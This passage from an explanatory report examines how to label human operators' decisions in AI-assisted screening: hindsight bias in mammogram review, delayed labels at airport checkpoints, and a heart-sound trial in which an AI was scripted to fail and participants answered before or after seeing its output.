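Reviewers who know the outcome can also judge the operator unfairly, because people tend to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened (hindsight bias). When radiologists re-examine old X-rays from women who later developed breast cancer, the share of cancers they consider missed ranges from 10% to 35%. Evans and colleagues say the result depends on whether the reviewers know about the later cancer. According to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected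 breast cancer*, up to half of breast cancers have a visible sign on an earlier X-ray, but the signs range from minor, benign-looking marks to obvious tumours. Hiding the outcome from reviewers and mixing in cases that turned out well gives a fairer test of what the operator could have seen.

A bad outcome doesn't always mean that the operator made a mistake. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* covers 901,133 Dutch screening examinations over 20 years. Doctors found 1,446 cancers between screening rounds, after radiologists had raised no alarm about the screening X-ray. Reviewers judged that the radiologists had missed 345 of these, or about 24%. A developer who labelled all 1,446 as radiologists' mistakes would be wrong in about three-quarters of cases, by the reviewers' standard. The outcome could still be the better label for a model meant to find signs that people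 can't see, although some of the tumours may not have been visible to any person or model at the time of the screening.

Such labels also arrive late. Evans and colleagues counted an X-ray as normal only if the woman had shown no sign of cancer for at least two years. At an airport, the label may never arrive. Staff search the bags that cause alarms, so they soon discover false alarms, but a weapon in a cleared bag usually leaves the checkpoint unnoticed, and a safe landing does not show that every bag on the flight was harmless. Searching a random sample of cleared bags by hand would provide some of the missing labels, much as sampling closed alerts does at Sophos.

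Finding rare errors through later review takes a lot of work. With 1% of bags holding a threat and 90% detection, staff would have to search about 45,000 cleared bags to find 50 missed threats. About 500 planted images would produce the same number of misses. Review takes much less work when mistakes are common, as with the overrides of drug-interaction alerts in the Harvard-affiliated practices.

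Reviewers also lack some of the information the operator had, which could be one reason the chart reviewers in Seoul agreed so little. An airport can store the full X-ray image of a bag, but the bag and its owner are gone by the time of the review. Operators could preserve some of this context by adding a short note when they depart from the usual response, if they have time.

### Asking for a judgment before showing the machine's answer

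Once operators have seen a machine's answer, their answers are no longer independent evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

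One proposed remedy is to have operators commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened, gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own.

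The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had written its answers so that it would gradually fail. It was right about 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and it was wrong about all of the last ten. For those ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording.

Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52%, and the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, chance could explain a gap of that size. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

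Participants became less confident in their first answers as the AI failed, although those answers did not become less accurate. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Other researchers have had more success with the remedy. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice about the ingredients of meals when the software made them think first, by having them either decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who first recorded a provisional answer agreed less often with an AI's reading of an X-ray, whether the AI was right or wrong. Making people answer first may therefore make them more independent without making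 them better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

The heart-sound trial was a harsh test, since few systems in use fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. Its participants also did the task in isolation, without a patient to examine, and could replay each recording as often as they liked, so the trial provides little evidence about how the remedy works under time pressure.

The remedy can still be useful to a developer collecting training data, however, even when it does not improve the final decision. In the trial, the first answers were more accurate than the final ones once the AI had begun to fail. A developer who keeps both can train on the first answer, which the AI did not influence, and compare the two to measure how much the AI changes people's answers. This requires operators to take the first answer seriously. A doctor in a hurry could click anything to reach the AI's advice,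 much as the physicians in Riyadh typed "CCCC" to get past an alert.
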